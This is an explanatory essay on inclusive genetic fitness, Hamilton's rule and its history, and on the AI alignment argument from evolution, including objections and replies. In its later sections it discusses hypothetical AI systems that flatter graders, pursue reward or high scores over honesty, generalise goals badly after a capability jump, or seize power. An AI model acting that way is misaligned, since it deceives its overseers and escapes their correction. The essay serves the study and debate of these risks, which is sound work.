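# Inclusive genetic fitness as a concept humans lacked until twentieth-century biology

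## What inclusive fitness is and how it entered the argument about AI

Inclusive fitness, or inclusive genetic fitness, measures how much an organism contributes to the spread of its own genes, both by having offspring and by affecting how many offspring its relatives have. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in two papers, which the London School of Economics blog post *Where does altruism come from* (2015) dates to 1963 and 1964. Biologists use the concept to study social behaviour, but it also figures in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some writers who expect advanced AI to be dangerous point out that evolution shaped humans by this measure, yet humans do not try to maximise it. They infer that an AI may likewise end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for. Critics answer that nobody could have pursued inclusive fitness before biologists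 described it.

### Natural selection and relatedness

Members of a species differ from one another partly because many genes come in more than one version, called alleles or gene variants. If the carriers of a variant leave more surviving offspring than average, that variant makes up a larger share of the next generation. This process is natural selection, and it involves no foresight or intention. In the classical sense, an organism's fitness is the number of its offspring that reach adulthood.

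Classical fitness easily explains sharp eyesight or thick fur, but it has more difficulty explaining behaviour that reduces an animal's own reproduction. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, gives the example of the worker honey bee, which has no offspring and spends her life gathering food for her mother's larvae. Biologists call such behaviour altruistic because it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's. Rubin stresses that the word implies nothing about morals or motives. One would expect a gene variant that promotes such behaviour to become rarer.

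In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) approached the puzzle through parental care. A variant that makes parents feed their young can spread, even though feeding them is a burden on the parents, because each offspring has a one-half chance of carrying a copy. Hamilton observed that a full sibling has the same chance. Helping a brother or sister can therefore spread a variant in much the same way as helping a son or daughter, and helping more distant relatives can do so more weakly.

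Relatedness, written r, measures this. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The cousin figure is the product of three one-half chances: that a given variant came from the parent on the shared side of the family, that this parent's sibling also has it, and that the sibling passed it to the cousin.

Relatedness measures genetic similarity beyond what chance would produce. In a population where nine in ten individuals carry a variant, two strangers will probably both have it, yet their relatedness is zero. Help given to strangers at random reaches carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers, so it doesn't change the variant's share of the population. Rubin defines relatedness, r, as the probability that a carrier's social partner also carries the variant, minus the probability that a non-carrier's partner does. If these probabilities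 are 80% and 30%, r is one half.

### Hamilton's definition and his rule

Hamilton's definition starts with the number of adult offspring an individual actually produces. It then removes the effects of neighbours, leaving the number the individual would have had without their help or harm. Finally, it adds the individual's own effects on how many offspring its neighbours have, with each effect multiplied by relatedness and harm counted as negative. According to Rubin, inclusive fitness differs from ordinary fitness in counting the offspring an organism causes rather than the offspring it has.

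A rule for social behaviour follows. Suppose an act costs the actor C offspring and gives a relative B extra offspring. The actor's inclusive fitness changes by rB − C, so natural selection favours the act when

rB > C.

*Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) calls this Hamilton's rule and treats it as the theory's central principle. The benefit must be more than twice the cost for a full sibling, more than four times for a half-sibling, and more than eight times for a first cousin. Hamilton illustrated the rule with imaginary organisms whose genes strictly determine their behaviour. None would die to save a single individual, but each would die to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins. Most real cases are less dramatic. A bird that gives an alarm call, for example, probably makes itself slightly more conspicuous to the predator, while a neighbour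 that had not noticed the danger becomes much safer.

### A worked example

Suppose an animal has two offspring but would have had only 1.5 without help from others. (The fraction is an average over many such animals.) Its own help lets its sister have two more offspring than she otherwise would, and its cousin four more.

| What counts | Offspring | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own offspring, 2, minus 0.5 owed to others | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
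| Extra offspring caused for the sister | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Extra offspring caused for the cousin | 4 | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| Inclusive fitness | | | 3 |

The cousin gains twice as many offspring as the sister but adds only half as much to the total. Whether the help is worth giving depends on how many offspring of its own the animal forgoes. If it forgoes 0.8, helping the sister is worthwhile under the rule, since 1 is more than 0.8, but helping the cousin is not, since 0.5 is less.

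People often mistakenly count all of the sister's children. Suppose she has five, three of whom she would have had anyway. Counting half of all five, or 2.5, would raise the animal's total from 3 to 4.5. But the animal's help did not produce those three, so they belong in the sister's total. Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, trace errors in the biological literature to counting relatives' fitness that the behaviour in question did not cause. For the same reason, having many nieces and nephews does not by itself give a person high inclusive fitness.

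Including the 0.5 offspring that the animal has because of others' help is a similar mistake, and it can reverse a prediction. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) considers a variant whose carriers each give up C offspring so that their full siblings have B more between them. A carrier's siblings tend to be carriers too, so the carrier also receives help, worth B/2 on average. Counting both the help it gives and the help it receives yields B/2 − C + B/2, which implies that the variant spreads whenever B is greater than C. The correct condition is that B/2 must be greater than C. If B is 3 and C is 2, the faulty sum predicts that the variant will spread, while the correct one predicts that it will decline.

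Wild and West add that how much help to remove depends on how much the population normally receives. In simple models of altruism, nobody normally helps, so the sum excludes all help. Where everyone normally receives some help, the sum includes that average amount and excludes only departures from it. The 0.5 in the example is best read as help beyond what a typical member of the population gets.

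The calculation also assumes that effects add up, as *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out. If two birds together raise four chicks and neither could raise any alone, addition offers no obvious way to divide the credit. Biologists have argued for years about how far this limits the theory. Birch and Okasha find that opponents often had different versions of Hamilton's rule in mind: an exact one that holds only when effects add, a statistical one that always holds, and an approximation for weak selection. The argument about AI requires only the much weaker claim that selection built human minds by a criterion roughly like inclusive fitness.

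### Goals and proxies

Animals do not calculate their inclusive fitness. Hamilton wrote only that each organism should evolve to behave so that it "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". Birch and Okasha describe a shortcut in which biologists imagine being the animal and ask what they should do to maximise inclusive fitness. The answer often predicts what will evolve, but it does not describe what goes on in the animal's head. Wild and West use the same shortcut when they model an animal that has a "change of heart" about leaving its birthplace, and they say plainly that the human language is only a device.

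An explicit goal is an outcome that an agent represents and chooses its actions to bring about. A chess player who gives up a bishop to force checkmate has checkmate as an explicit goal. A worker bee that feeds larvae raises her inclusive fitness without needing to represent it, and a father who gets up at night for a crying baby usually raises his without thinking about gene copies.

Animals and people mostly pursue proxies for fitness, things that went along with it in the conditions their ancestors lived in. Sweet food is a standard example, and sex and status are others. When sweetness was mainly a sign of ripe fruit, a taste for it led to useful calories, but now it also leads to soft drinks. The desire for sex used to produce children fairly reliably, but a couple with contraception can satisfy it for decades and have none.

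A proxy can itself be an explicit goal. Someone may plan deliberately for twenty years to become a judge, with the judgeship as the goal rather than genetic fitness. We can tell which of two things an agent is after by looking at cases where it can get one without the other. Contraception allows sex without reproduction, which is why it comes up so often in the debate about AI.

### The argument from evolution

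Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure scores the network's output with a formula called the loss function, then adjusts the numbers slightly in whatever direction improves the score, and repeats. The usual method, gradient descent, changes the numbers in a network according to a selection criterion, the loss, much as natural selection changes the mix of genes in a population according to fitness.

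Yudkowsky (2022) uses this parallel as part of his case in *AGI ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone, hosted on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that natural selection optimised very hard for an exact and simple criterion, yet "humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness". Training an AI hard on an exact loss function therefore need not make the AI represent that function internally, let alone keep pursuing it when circumstances change. He concludes that a plan will fail if it assumes that optimising a system for some simple concept will produce a system that aims at it. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay critical of the argument, summarises it in three steps: evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness, humans did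 not end up explicitly optimising for it (they use contraception), and so an AI optimised for human values should not be expected to optimise explicitly for those values.

Yudkowsky also argues that this should happen because training can correct false beliefs more readily than wrong goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so training can correct it. A goal that matches the criterion throughout training and departs from it only elsewhere causes no failures that training could correct. Before contraception, wanting sex and wanting descendants would often have led to the same behaviour, so selection rarely favoured one over the other. He concludes that abilities carry over to new conditions better than goals do, since human intelligence was good enough to get people to the Moon, but humans did not become similarly devoted to inclusive fitness.

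The timing also worries him. On his account, human behaviour stayed linked to fitness through the rise of farming, and the link broke only later, when contraception and much other technology arrived very quickly by the standards of natural selection. An AI might similarly behave as its developers intend through most of its development, then stop doing so after a rapid gain in capability.

Yudkowsky describes human evolution as the only known case in which an outer process of optimisation produced a general intelligence. A single case can show that such a process need not install its own criterion as a goal, but not how often the goal is left out, or whether it would be under conditions quite unlike those of human evolution. His version makes two claims: that the mind may never represent the criterion, and that it may not pursue the criterion even if it does represent it. Human prehistory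 plainly illustrates the first. Whether the human case also supports the second is harder to say, and it matters a good deal for AI because of how developers train language models.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the dispute

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The network can better predict what someone will write about a broken promise if it has learned what promises are and why people resent it when others break them. It acquires many human concepts in this way before anyone trains it to behave as an assistant.

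Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model answers questions or attempts tasks, and its results receive a score, called the reward, from human graders, another model or an automatic check. Training then strengthens whatever inside the network produced the high-scoring behaviour. The model need not come to want reward, just as humans did not come to want fitness. Dispositions to be honest and to flatter the grader can both grow stronger if both earn high scores.

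The order of these stages weakens the comparison with evolution. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, observes that current systems must grasp what people mean by helpfulness or honesty very early. He thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape the systems' motives, though he grants that a system can understand a concept perfectly well without caring about it. Natural selection could not have shaped human motives through the concept of inclusive fitness in this way, because humans lacked that concept until the twentieth century.

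The objection is that humans' failure to pursue inclusive fitness is weak evidence about AI, because humans lacked the concept while selection was shaping them. The reply is that this cannot be the main explanation, because people who learn about inclusive fitness still do not make it their goal.

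## The objection, the reply and what each would show

### A fact both sides accept

The objection starts from the fact, which pessimists themselves point out, that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Yudkowsky opens *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, with this fact and asks why natural selection did not produce people who care only about inclusive genetic fitness. Such people would have sex only to reproduce, eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and give up sweets as soon as sweets stopped helping. Yudkowsky sees nothing impossible in this, since a creature that wanted only to reproduce, and knew that it would starve without food, would eat without needing a separate feeling of hunger.

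However, an agent that set out to maximise inclusive fitness would have to know a great deal about how behaviour affects reproduction, much of which biologists have only recently come to understand. Yudkowsky's examples are reciprocal altruism, in which an animal helps another that is likely to return the favour, and costly signalling, in which an animal shows its quality through a display that is too demanding to fake. Without such knowledge, he writes, the agent would "fall flat on its face". Selection could in principle have built the knowledge in, but only by replacing the brain's existing rewards with a quite different system, and he thinks selection works far too slowly for that.

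So Yudkowsky agrees that missing knowledge is part of the explanation, but he doesn't expect learning the concept to change what people want. Near the end of the essay, he imagines humans learning about evolution, considering whether to devote themselves to genetic fitness, and asking, "Where's the fun in that?"

### The objection

Carlsmith directs his version of the objection at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, the book's central argument starts from the premise that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rated behaviour during training. Natural selection is one of the book's main comparisons. Carlsmith replies that pointing human motives at inclusive fitness "wasn't even an option" for natural selection, whereas AIs will plausibly have the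 relevant concepts early in training.

Carlsmith treats this as one difference among many. He also mentions that researchers who look inside neural networks often find representations that humans can recognise, though he warns that these are the ones researchers are most likely to find and report. He is struck by how well fairly simple training has worked, since the resulting good behaviour mostly carries over to unfamiliar situations. He thinks the objection only makes one premise of the pessimists' argument less likely, and he still finds it plausible that the motives of AIs will turn out to be strange. His main disagreement with the book is that he thinks an AI with strange motives could still be safe if it reliably refused to seize power.

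A reader of the book made the same point in an online discussion, with more emphasis on how people learn. Human brains contain little knowledge at birth. Human culture took roughly 200,000 years to arrive at the idea of inclusive fitness, and a person today still needs 15 or 20 years of life to learn it. The reader concluded that evolution had no way to direct human desires at inclusive fitness, whereas a language model absorbs much of human knowledge in pretraining. Someone replied that knowing about inclusive fitness doesn't stop people from wanting ice cream. The reader agreed, but said the claim was that evolution could easily have made people want fitness instead of ice cream if the concept had been innate.

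The reader asked what selection could have done if humans had had the idea all along. The reply about ice cream instead describes what happens when someone who already has desires learns a new idea.

### What the missing concept could explain

"Humans lacked the concept" can explain people's indifference to inclusive fitness in several ways, and they do not all stand or fall together.

The simplest explanation is that nobody could intend to maximise inclusive fitness without some idea of it, which is almost true by the definition of an explicit goal. This fully explains the behaviour of a medieval farmer or a prehistoric hunter, but it does not show what either would have done after learning evolutionary biology. It also leaves open whether they aimed at something similar, such as having many surviving grandchildren.

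Another explanation is that natural selection could not have favoured a gene variant that made people devote themselves to inclusive fitness on learning of it. Where nobody ever learned of it, carriers of the variant would have behaved just like everyone else. Similarly, a variant that lets adults digest milk gives no advantage in a population that never drinks milk.

An online post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings supply the reward, develops this thought. In the comments under *Thoughts about how RLHF and related prosaic approaches could …*, the poster lists what evolution would have needed in order to make humans pursue inclusive fitness:

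- Some people would sometimes have to want it and make plans for it.
- They would have to carry out those plans.
- The plans would have to succeed, so that the planners did not simply think too much and die.
- Genes would have to influence how strongly people tended to do all this.

The poster argues that the first condition failed, so the process never began. But the failure of any other condition would also have stopped it, and some of those conditions have little to do with whether people had the concept. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* gives the example of a dragonfly, whose brain is too small to understand fitness. A larger brain would need more space and energy than a dragonfly's way of life allows, so the insect is fitter without one. The essay treats deliberate fitness-seeking in humans as a similar case. If that is right, people who understood inclusive fitness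 and pursued it might still have been less fit than people who simply liked sex and children.

For AI, this makes it important to know whether aiming directly at the selection criterion helps during training. It may well help more often than in human evolution. A model that works out what its graders are looking for can often score better by trying to provide it, and it doesn't also have to meet bodily needs such as finding food.

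The remaining explanation is that the genome contained no learned concept that a desire could be attached to. A genome helps build a brain but does not contain what the brain later learns. When a person understands inclusive fitness, the idea is stored in brain connections formed through reading and conversation. According to the RLHF post, the genome had no compact "knob" that evolution could turn to make people value genetic fitness. A trained language model already has some understanding of kindness, so it should in principle be possible to find that understanding in the network and strengthen its influence.

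*The evolution argument sucks* (2026) makes a stronger version of the objection. It argues that genes plainly cannot specify an organism that will reliably want a highly abstract goal as an adult, whatever environment it grows up in. If so, evolution's failure to do this is extremely weak evidence about AI training, which adjusts the network itself. The post suggests that a closer parallel would be developers trying to give an AI a goal by choosing only its architecture and a few training settings, without controlling what it learned. That would probably fail, but no developers are trying to do it.

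This explanation hardly depends on when Hamilton published his papers. Even if a prehistoric people had taught their children about inclusive fitness for a thousand generations, genes would still have needed some way to make that particular concept attractive. The obstacle cannot be absolute, though, since people want things that no gene describes. Some people strongly want to be a judge, for example, although that office exists only because of human institutions. Genes seem able to influence desires for learned things at least indirectly, in this case probably through a wish for status.

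It is also uncertain how much it helps for an AI model to have the right concept. The RLHF post points out that much depends on why a model gives a highly rated answer. If a model gives a kind answer because it is playing the part of a kind person, training may strengthen something like kindness. If it gives the same answer because it has worked out that kindness will score well, training will strengthen that reasoning instead. A commenter adds that many concepts are close to kindness, such as "text that a user would call kind if asked". Pretraining gives a model those concepts too, and high ratings alone may not distinguish between them.

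### The reply

Soares gave the reply in 2022, in a post about what he calls the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to fields far from anything in its training, but the good behaviour developers saw in training does not. Human evolution is his central analogy. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. They cannot do either for the sake of inclusive fitness because they cannot do the necessary reasoning. Humans can, yet Soares observes that they did not start eating and having sex for that reason. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to make them give up enjoying good food and calculate their fitness instead.

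Soares adds in a footnote that smarter humans are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their ordinary pleasures with explicit fitness maximisation. He explains this difference by arguing that many kinds of task teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a learning system tends to learn them from many starting points. He sees nothing that pulls a system's goals as strongly towards what its developers want.

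In the same post, Soares argues that language models' understanding of ethics offers little reassurance, because a model's skill at answering moral questions is little evidence of what it will pursue when it becomes much more capable. By analogy, chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to conclude that, if both were made much more intelligent, chimpanzees would be more willing than squirrels to give up their hunger drives once they understood inclusive fitness.

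Later that year, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares proposed a test for readers who suspected they did care about fitness after all. He asked whether they would accept being killed now so that their atoms could be used to build something that maximises the inclusive fitness of their particular genes as effectively as those atoms can. An agent that cared only about inclusive fitness would regard this as practically the best offer it could receive, but most people would find it abhorrent. Soares says he would accept a similar offer from something that would pursue what he would value on full reflection, partly because he would expect it to bring him back, so his refusal of the genetic version isn't just a refusal to die.

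Fear of death plays no part in a milder offer. Someone proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with calculations that serve the same purpose for your fitness more reliably. If this would make you seem dull to potential partners, the offer also makes you attractive enough to compensate exactly. Anyone who still refuses must care about something besides fitness. Soares grants that evolution would probably already have found any small change to human psychology that greatly raised fitness, but this does not affect the test, which concerns what people want.

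Soares distinguishes two claims. The modest one is that humans trade inclusive fitness off against other things. The much stronger one is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about inclusive fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The reply depends only on the modest claim, which doesn't even have to be true of everyone. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may really care about spreading their genes.

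The reply refutes the idea that people fail to pursue inclusive fitness merely because they have never heard of it. It also shows that a mind can understand the criterion that shaped it without caring about it. But Carlsmith already accepts that understanding a concept is different from caring about it, as did the reader who asked about ice cream.

Simplicia, the optimist in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, is another careful critic. Her pessimist opponent, Doomimir, says human evolution has disproved the expectation that training on a reward produces a mind that pursues that reward. Simplicia calls this expectation a really dumb idea and hopes he manages to talk people out of it. She thinks the result depends on what developers train for and how, and that they can learn to predict it. The human example is much weaker evidence against her view than against the one Doomimir attacks.

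### Learning before selection and learning after it

The counter-reply is that people who learn about inclusive fitness today already have most of their desires, and selection shaped their bodies and brains while nobody had the concept. A student can learn the concept from Hamilton's papers, but selection could have shaped her response to it only if her ancestors had known it too. If selection could not favour fitness-seekers, or genes could not attach a desire to the idea, we should expect the indifference that Soares describes.

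A fairer test would involve a population in which people had understood inclusive fitness from childhood for thousands of generations. Those who cared about it more could have left more descendants, and we could then see whether their distant descendants pursued it. No such population exists, because only two or three generations have passed since 1964, and most people in them have probably never thought much about the subject.

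Yudkowsky himself once suggested, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, that a billion more years of natural selection might turn an intelligent species into true fitness maximisers. He mentions a novel, *The Mote in God's Eye*, in which something like this happens. This passing suggestion is not evidence, but it emphasises the slowness of evolution rather than a general tendency of selection to leave its criterion, fitness, out of the minds it produces.

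Language models, with human concepts already in place from pretraining, are closer to the imaginary population than to the student.

Quintin Pope, another critic of the comparison with evolution, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that evolution differs even more from AI training. He points out that evolution works on two levels. Genes set up a brain, which then learns for a lifetime from its own rewards and prediction errors. Pope conservatively estimates that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the species' genes. He regards ancestral and modern humans as the results of separate training runs, because each brain learns afresh in the world it is born into. Pessimists often describe modern humans instead as a system that evolution trained in one environment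 and then moved to another. Pope thinks this two-level arrangement, which AI developers do not use, makes a near-total mismatch between human values and inclusive fitness easy to predict.

In Pope's terms, a biology lesson is a tiny part of one such training run. The pupil's brain has already had years of rewards for food, play and approval, and it gets no special reward for thoughts about gene copies, so there is little reason to expect the lesson to reorganise the rest of what the brain has learned.

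The counter-reply limits what the pessimists' example can show, but it provides no opposing example. Nobody has observed natural selection working for a long time on minds that understood it, so we cannot conclude from human history that such minds would have adopted fitness as a goal. The contrast in timing is also weaker for some concepts than for others. A language model may have a good grasp of honesty before reinforcement learning begins, but an AI that became far more capable might form new and better ideas about what its developers had wanted only after its motives had settled, much like the student with Hamilton's papers.

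### A worked comparison

Comparing likelihoods shows how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. The likelihood of an observation on a hypothesis is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true. An observation with a likelihood of 0.8 on one hypothesis and 0.2 on another favours the first by 4 to 1. If the likelihoods are equal, the observation favours neither, however remarkable it is.

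Pope uses this reasoning against Soares in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, an article by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. As Pope reads him, Soares thinks that humanity's sudden rise was almost certain if optimisation processes generally tend to produce sharp left turns, and very unlikely if they do not. Pope thinks that peculiarities of evolution made the rise almost certain either way, and concludes that it is no evidence that such a general tendency exists.

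The same method applies to inclusive fitness. Consider three hypotheses:

- **S:** Understanding the selection criterion is enough to make a mind adopt it as a goal.
- **R:** Selection installs its criterion as a goal, provided that minds can represent the criterion while selection is shaping them.
- **P:** Selection produces proxies even when minds can represent the criterion.

The likelihoods in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.

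| Observation | On S | On R | On P | P against S | P against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pursued inclusive fitness before 1964 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| People who learn of it do not adopt it | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| People have no overriding wish for grandchildren | – | 0.3 | 0.9 | – | 3 to 1 |

The objection is partly correct. People's failure to pursue inclusive fitness before 1964 was practically certain under every hypothesis, so we can't use it to decide which one is true.

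The indifference of people who have since learned the concept is strong evidence against S. If understanding the concept were enough, many biologists would be devoted to their inclusive fitness. Starting from a probability of one third for each hypothesis, the observation lowers S to less than 3% and raises R to about 47% and P to 50%. It barely changes R relative to P, because R concerns only what happens when selection acts on minds that already have the concept. The observation is given a probability of 0.9 under R and 0.95 under P to allow for the chance that minds of the kind R describes would also pick up such goals a little more easily later on. A critic could reasonably make the two numbers equal, and the observation would then not help decide between R and P.

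The reply therefore rules out S, but the more serious disagreement is between R and P. To test between them, we need a close proxy for inclusive fitness that people could represent while selection was still shaping them. The number of grandchildren is the obvious candidate, since people could count grandchildren long before they knew about genes. If selection readily installed any criterion that minds could represent, we might expect people to value having grandchildren above almost everything else, but most do not seem to. With S excluded and the likelihoods in the table, this observation raises the probability of P to about 76% and lowers that of R to about 24%.

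R would not necessarily be good news about AI, either. According to R, a mind comes to pursue the criterion by which selection shapes it, which in reinforcement learning is the reward. Developers may want honesty, but if graders sometimes give high scores to convincing falsehoods, an AI that adopted this criterion would pursue high scores over honesty. Even Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, accepts that a system might come to value having its reward button pressed. A model's early grasp of human concepts is reassuring only if training leads it to pursue the right ones.

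### Which numbers a critic would dispute

The value of 0.05 matters least. A defender of S might raise it to 0.2, arguing that few people have understood inclusive fitness well enough for the test to count, but the result would still favour P over S by almost 5 to 1. The larger objection is that hardly anyone believes S, so evidence against it adds little to the argument about AI.

The likelihood of 0.3 on R matters most, and much of the dispute about the human case is about that number. In the discussion under the RLHF post, one reader argued that evolution would have made people plan for many grandchildren if a missing concept had been the real obstacle, while the poster thought that it had partly done so. Someone who believes that genes cannot easily attach desires to learned ideas might say that grandchildren are a poor test of R, since "grandchild" is a learned idea too. Raising the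 likelihood to 0.8 on these grounds would reduce the ratio from 3:1 to about 1.1:1. A pessimist could answer that the idea is extremely simple and that people have had it for a very long time. Lowering the likelihood to 0.1 would increase the ratio to 9:1.

Other critics would reject the choice of hypotheses. Simplicia would not accept R as it stands, because she thinks the result depends on the details of training. Evolution provided very sparse guidance, since the only feedback was which gene variants became more common, and this left open how minds should bring that about. AI developers can check a model's answers on an enormous number of examples, and she expects such dense supervision to constrain what the model learns much more tightly. If she is right, P could be true of natural selection but false of AI training.

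Mowshowitz and Pope disagree about whether human indifference to genetic fitness should have surprised anyone. Mowshowitz imagines a history in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and humans consciously worked mostly for their genetic fitness. He argues that it would be crazy to learn of such a history and not change one's expectations about AI, so what actually happened must be evidence as well. Pope replies in his comment that such a history is close to impossible and would break almost all his models of how optimisation works.

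Both may be right. Suppose, again only for illustration, that humans had a 2% chance of consciously pursuing fitness on R and a 0.1% chance on P. Seeing them do it would have favoured R by 20 to 1, which is the kind of upheaval Mowshowitz has in mind. Seeing them not do it favours P by only 0.999 to 0.98, or about 1.02 to 1. An observation can be weak evidence even when its opposite would have been very strong evidence, because the opposite was so unlikely on both R and P.

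A critic might accept all the numbers but question their use, because they concern natural selection and the conclusion concerns neural networks. *The evolution argument sucks* accepts that evolution shows a selection process can produce a mind whose goals differ from the selection criterion. But it compares drawing any stronger conclusion to predicting one war's casualties from the average of all past wars, when direct information about that war is available. By 2026 researchers had a good deal of direct evidence about how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations. The post maintains that even poor evidence of this kind is better than a broad comparison with evolution.

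The values of about 1 in the first row, which seem the safest in the table, assume that nobody understood inclusive fitness, even roughly, before Hamilton described it. If some people had grasped the idea several generations earlier, S would predict that they adopted it as a goal, and their failure to do so would count against S just as ours does. Earlier understanding would make little difference to R unless the idea had been widespread long enough for natural selection to act on how people responded to it.

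## Evidence from the history of biology

Nobody had the full concept of inclusive fitness before the 1960s, but several biologists had published parts of it earlier. The British geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out the case of brothers and sisters in 1930, and his colleague J. B. S. Haldane extended the reasoning to cousins in 1955. Other parts, such as counting children and telling close relatives from distant ones, never required biology. The conclusions we can draw from people's failure to pursue inclusive fitness depend on which of these parts they lacked, and for how long.

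### Darwin and the sterile insects

A worker ant normally leaves no offspring, so she cannot pass on whatever makes her a good worker. This made it hard to explain how natural selection could have produced workers so well suited to their tasks, and in *The Origin of Species* (1859) Darwin listed sterile insects among the difficulties for his theory. He believed that the difficulty disappears once we remember that "selection may be applied to the family, as well as to the individual", and he compared this to selection in farming. Cooking a tasty vegetable destroys it, but the gardener sows seeds of the same stock. When a slaughtered animal turns out to have well-marbled meat, cattle breeders breed from its family.

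Darwin understood that an individual without offspring could affect evolution through its relatives, but he could not say by how much because he did not know how inheritance works. In 1866 Gregor Mendel published experiments on peas showing that parents pass on discrete factors, later called genes, which do not blend in the offspring. Few biologists noticed his results until botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Before then, no one could reason that a brother has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of a particular rare gene that his sibling carries.

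Biologists also needed a numerical idea of fitness. *Hamiltonian inclusive fitness*, a history of the concept, credits the idea of fitness to Darwin and the word to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, and dates its quantitative form to the early twentieth century. Fitness in this sense is relative. A farmer's genes are becoming rarer if he has six surviving children and his neighbours average eight, even if he thinks he has done well.

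### Fisher's caterpillars and heroes

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Fisher asked how insects could have evolved to taste bad. A bird that bites a foul-tasting caterpillar may leave similar ones alone, but the bitten caterpillar usually dies, so its taste seems to do it no good. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (Frank, 2013) quotes Fisher's solution, which applies to caterpillars that live in groups. The bird's next meal would probably have been a sibling of the first. Fisher reasoned that protecting a sibling counts half as much as protecting oneself, but that the protection may extend to a large brood. If the bird spares six siblings, the gene variant for bad taste benefits as much as if three caterpillars certain to carry it had survived.

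Fisher offered a similar explanation for heroism. He thought some tribal peoples admired it far beyond the point where it benefited the hero, and that this admiration could have evolved because a hero's fame helped his relatives. Glory would then be a proxy for the success of his family's genes, which the hero would promote as a side effect of seeking to be remembered.

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, a short letter to a journal, Hamilton (1963) called Fisher's caterpillar passage probably the earliest precise statement of one case of his own principle. He added that Fisher did not seem to think selection could work through more distant relatives, although people usually have more of them. For someone with two siblings and eight first cousins, total relatedness to each group is 1 (2 × 1/2 for the siblings and 8 × 1/8 for the cousins).

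### Haldane's tribes and drowning children

In *The Causes of Evolution*, Haldane (1932) pointed out that natural selection does not favour many of the qualities people admire. Christian saints and winners of the Victoria Cross, Britain's highest award for bravery, often died young, and most of the saints had no children. He doubted that humans have many genes for altruism in general. But he described altruism that helps descendants and near relations survive as "a kind of Darwinian fitness", and expected natural selection to spread it.

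This wording is close to inclusive fitness, but Haldane's mathematics dealt with tribes rather than degrees of kinship. In his model, altruism reduces a person's expected number of offspring by a fraction k. Everyone in the tribe benefits in proportion to the number of altruists, and the gain reaches K if all members are altruists. A single altruist in a tribe of N people therefore raises everyone's expected offspring, including his own, by K/N, so he has a net gain only if K/N is greater than k. In a tribe of 20 where altruism reduces a person's expected offspring by 2%, K would have to exceed 40%.

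Even then, the others in the tribe enjoy the benefit without making the sacrifice, so they multiply faster than the altruist. Haldane recognised this and suggested that when a growing tribe splits, most of the altruists may happen to end up in one part, which then grows faster than the other. Hamilton thought Haldane had not sufficiently stressed that without such reshuffling, the gene for altruism must eventually disappear.

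Haldane came much closer in a 1955 article, excerpted on the web page *Haldane on kin selection, 1955*. He asks the reader to imagine carrying a rare gene that makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning themselves. On average, one rescuer would drown for every ten children saved.

| Child rescued | Chance that the child has the gene | Copies saved for each copy lost |
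|---|---|---|
| Own child, brother or sister | 1/2 | 5 |
| Grandchild or nephew | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 1.25 |
| First cousin once removed | 1/16 | 0.625 |

Haldane gave the first two ratios himself. For a first cousin, he said only that the effect was very slight, and for a cousin once removed, that the population was more likely to lose the gene than gain it. Hamilton's rule gives the same results when the benefit is ten times the cost.

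Haldane then remarked that he had twice pulled possibly drowning people out of the water and had no time for such calculations either time. He added that "Paleolithic men did not make them." He thus stated much of the objection's factual premise nine years before Hamilton's main paper. He also assumed that selection would have had to work through people's impulses, since they were not doing the calculations.

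Writers disagree about how much credit Haldane deserves. *2. Relatedness and altruism*, a post on a philosophy blog, suggests that he may have been the first to glimpse how much the idea could explain, though Fisher had grasped the basic point two decades earlier. An interview published by Web of Stories gives him less credit, saying that he did nothing with the idea and stated it only for the easy case of a rare gene. Strangers almost certainly lack a rare gene, so one can just count the copies that a rescue saves, whereas with a common gene one must also allow for the copies that strangers carry.

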